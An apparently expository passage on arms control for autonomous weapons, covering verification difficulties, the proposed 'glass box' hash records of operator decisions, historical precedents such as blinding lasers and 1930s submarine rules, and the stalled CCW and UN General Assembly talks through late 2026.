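The most serious objection is that rivals would cheat and become faster than the states that comply. Its force depends on how much a state would gain by cheating. In the delegation game, a state with accident losses of 0.5 gains 0.5 by secretly delegating while its rival keeps human approval. If exposure would lower its payoff by 2, through sanctions or because the rival then delegates too, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes 25 per cent. If its accident losses are above 1, it gains nothing by cheating on a rival that complies. In that case even weak verification may be enough, because each side needs only reassurance that the other is complying.

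Cold War inspectors had physical objects to count. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspectors could watch them burn or explode. Inspectors could not check autonomous weapons in the same way, because a drone that waits for approval and one that does not can have the same airframe, camera, computer and radio, and differ only in a few lines of code.

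Some weapons can be identified from their hardware as impossible for a human to supervise. The Molniya drones that flew at Zaporizhzhia, for example, had no antennas. An inspector who finds neither a radio nor a cable can rule out a human on the loop, but finding a radio does not establish that anyone will use it.

Reading the code would help inspectors, but a state that showed it to them might reveal how to fool or jam its weapons. Inspectors could instead run trials, as regulators do with cars, but software can be written to behave differently during a test. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and ran the engine cleanly only during the test. Researchers found the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. To make the equivalent check on a weapon, inspectors would have to observe it in a war.

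Sampling makes the number of weapons less of a problem for inspectors. If 5 per cent of a state's drones carried forbidden software, inspectors who examined 60 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the treaty is mostly meant to control the software that weapons will run in a crisis, and a state could install forbidden software the night before a war, after inspectors had checked the drones and found nothing.

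Hardware could slow the removal of human control. American nuclear weapons have had coded locks since the 1960s, and a drone could have a similar lock that releases its warhead only after receiving a code from a control station. To remove the person, an army would then have to refit every drone, which might take weeks and attract attention. But jamming could block the code and disarm the drone, so states would probably accept such locks only for weapons they did not expect to use near jammers.

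### The glass box

Another approach is to keep evidence of human control without trying to prove anything about the software. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), written for a group of scholars who favour a ban. They called the device that would store the evidence a "glass box", after the black box that records an aircraft's flight.

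A system of this kind would work in four steps:

1. During each attack, the control station records what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and when.
2. A sealed device turns the record into a hash, a short string of characters that comes out differently if anyone alters even one part of the record.
3. The state gives the hash to an international organisation and keeps the record itself secret.
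4. If someone later questions the attack, the state hands over that one record. The organisation computes the hash again and checks that it matches.

The hash reveals nothing about the attack, so a state could submit thousands without giving away its tactics. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 10,000 attacks would take up less space than most photographs.

A matching record would be good evidence that nobody had changed it since the attack. It could also show how long the operator had to think. If a target appeared on the screen at 14:03:10 and the operator approved it at 14:03:22, the operator had 12 seconds. If one person approved 40 targets in 40 seconds, the record would show that human control was mostly nominal.

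The glass box has several weaknesses. A hash proves that a record is unchanged, but a state could feed the device false data from the start by having a program press the button instead of an operator. The seal makes this harder, but the state owns the equipment and has plenty of time to tamper with it unobserved. A state could also keep a second fleet without boxes, or claim that the enemy destroyed the control station and its records. No government will readily give an international body details of its attacks during a war.

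The main weakness of a glass box is that it provides evidence only after the fighting. It cannot stop a flash war, and it can deter one only if leaders expect somebody to examine the records and care about the result. It would be most useful in peacetime, when states could show each other records from exercises, and after small incidents that both sides want to contain.

### Blinding lasers and submarines

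Supporters of an early ban often point to blinding lasers. In October 1995 the members of the CCW, the UN convention on conventional weapons, banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies had hardly used them by then, though the United States had been developing some and a Chinese company had displayed one at an arms fair. No army is known to have used them widely since, even though the ban has no inspections.

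The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2015 that the ban on blinding lasers is a poor precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers gave armies little that other weapons did not, and the ban was narrow enough to allow lasers for range-finding and guidance. But autonomous weapons have many uses, several armies already had them, and for some tasks there is no good substitute. Crootof is right that a ban on all autonomous weapons would be far harder to obtain and keep. Her argument has less force against a narrow ban, which could copy the laser protocol by forbidding one dangerous design and allowing the rest of the technology.

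The submarine rules of the 1930s are a less encouraging precedent, and probably a closer one. A 1930 treaty and a 1936 protocol, which Germany joined, barred a submarine from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. To obey, a submarine had to surface, where even a small gun could sink it, and the merchant ship could radio for help.

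On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. The submarine's captain had apparently mistaken the liner for an armed ship. Germany then dropped its restrictions on submarine attacks in stages. The United States had entered the First World War largely because of such attacks, yet within hours of Pearl Harbor in December 1941 it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

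States kept their submarines and promised only to limit how they used them, so a single order could break the promise. A promise to keep a human in the loop has the same weakness, and it too would be hardest to keep in wartime. Restraint over poison gas held better in the Second World War. Britain and Germany both had gas but did not use it against each other in battle, largely because each expected the other to reply in kind. Such restraint might also hold for autonomous weapons, but only if neither side thought it could win before the other replied.

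### The talks in Geneva, 2013 to 2026

CCW members agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings from 2014, set up a group of government experts that first met in 2017, and adopted eleven non-binding principles in 2019. In December 2021 the convention's review conference, held about every five years, failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. If each member independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to a proposal, the chance of all of them agreeing would be only 28 per cent. States do not decide independently, but the rule favours those that oppose action. The convention's last new protocol dates from 2003 and deals with clearing unexploded munitions.

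In 2023 the members asked the expert group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Dutch chair developed a draft, which states revised at each session. In September 2025, 42 countries declared it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did. The group then agreed on a final version, which contains the definition.

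Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the experts negotiate a new protocol over 25 days in 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and gives the most detailed public account of what followed.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked delegates for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to talk informally. Procedural disputes had already prevented real debate at earlier meetings, and it had been difficult to find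 anyone willing to chair the conference (Reaching Critical Will, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*).

Early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to the legal news service Jurist. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording then changed:

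| When | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal force undecided |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

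Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", although the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November.

Under the deal, the experts will "elaborate", or draft, an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. A mandate to "negotiate" a protocol would have committed states to aim for a treaty. Under this mandate, a single state can accept two more years of drafting and then refuse to make the result law.

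Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the glass might be "half full or half empty", according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss view has some merit, since drafting an instrument goes further than listing its possible elements, but this is a small advance for three years' work.

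The new instrument will also come under humanitarian law, which mainly protects civilians and limits suffering. A treaty written for those purposes might restrict weapons that target people but do little to reduce the risk that two navies' autonomous swarms start a war.

### Why some states object

Russia argued in Geneva that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that Russia cited its own 2024 working paper, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Russia has also presented itself as a defender of the CCW. It voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons because, it said, the text sought to undermine what states had created under the convention (United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023)). Three years later Russia blocked the convention's own agenda, which is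 hard to reconcile with that explanation.

The United States also prefers the CCW. In a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, it called the expert group "the best forum" for the subject and promised to work there on shared understandings of responsible use. In Geneva it proposed five more years of talks on non-binding guidelines. In a 2018 paper, it also argued that early restrictions could prevent states from developing weapons that spare civilians. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*, diplomats accused Russia of deliberate stalling but thought the Americans were looking for a compromise.

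At best, existing law is enough to meet the humanitarian objections. It forbids attacks on civilians and requires commanders to take precautions, but it sets no minimum time for human decisions and does not limit how fast two warring states' swarms may destroy each other. Addressing concerns about speed therefore requires new rules, even if every existing rule works perfectly, though the new rules need not come from a treaty.

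EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, like Russia and the United States, resisted binding rules, according to a *Politico* report cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. China and Iran reportedly showed some willingness to accept a new protocol, but China defines an unacceptable weapon so narrowly that it could sign one and give up almost nothing.

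### The General Assembly route

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Its disarmament committee votes on a resolution about autonomous weapons each autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes on it in December.

| Year | Committee, for and against | Full Assembly, for and against |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5 | 152–4 |
| 2024 | 161–3 | 166–3 |
| 2025 | 156–5 | 164–6 |
| 2026 | 163–5 | |

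More states have voted for these resolutions than support a treaty, because the resolutions have called for only modest steps. The first, in 2023, requested a report. The second led to talks in New York in 2025 that were open to every state for the first time (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). The third called on CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". The United States supported the first two and voted against the third.

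The 2025 resolution addresses the argument from speed more directly than the Geneva talks have, listing an arms race, miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the dangers. But states that agree on a danger may still disagree on a remedy, even a modest one. That same autumn the committee considered a resolution calling for humans to keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. The United Nations recorded 118 votes for it and 9 against, with the United States, Russia, Britain and France among those opposed.

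The Assembly could go further and start treaty negotiations by majority vote. It did something similar in 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty that March, and the Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. States can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did with landmines after the CCW failed to ban them. The landmine treaty took about 14 months from the first invitation to signature in December 1997. Løvold thinks that states serious about restricting autonomous weapons will now have to go outside the CCW.

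A treaty among willing states would be quicker to negotiate and probably stricter, but the states most likely to fight a flash war would probably stay out. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the landmine treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave it. A treaty without the major powers could still discourage companies from supplying banned weapons and make using them more embarrassing, but it would do little to prevent a flash war between two rival fleets whose governments had refused to sign.

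The committee's vote in autumn 2026 did not start negotiations either, though 163 states voted in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). By 5 December, the full Assembly did not appear to have voted on the new resolution, and no group of states seemed to have begun treaty talks elsewhere. The CCW experts are due to start drafting in 2027.
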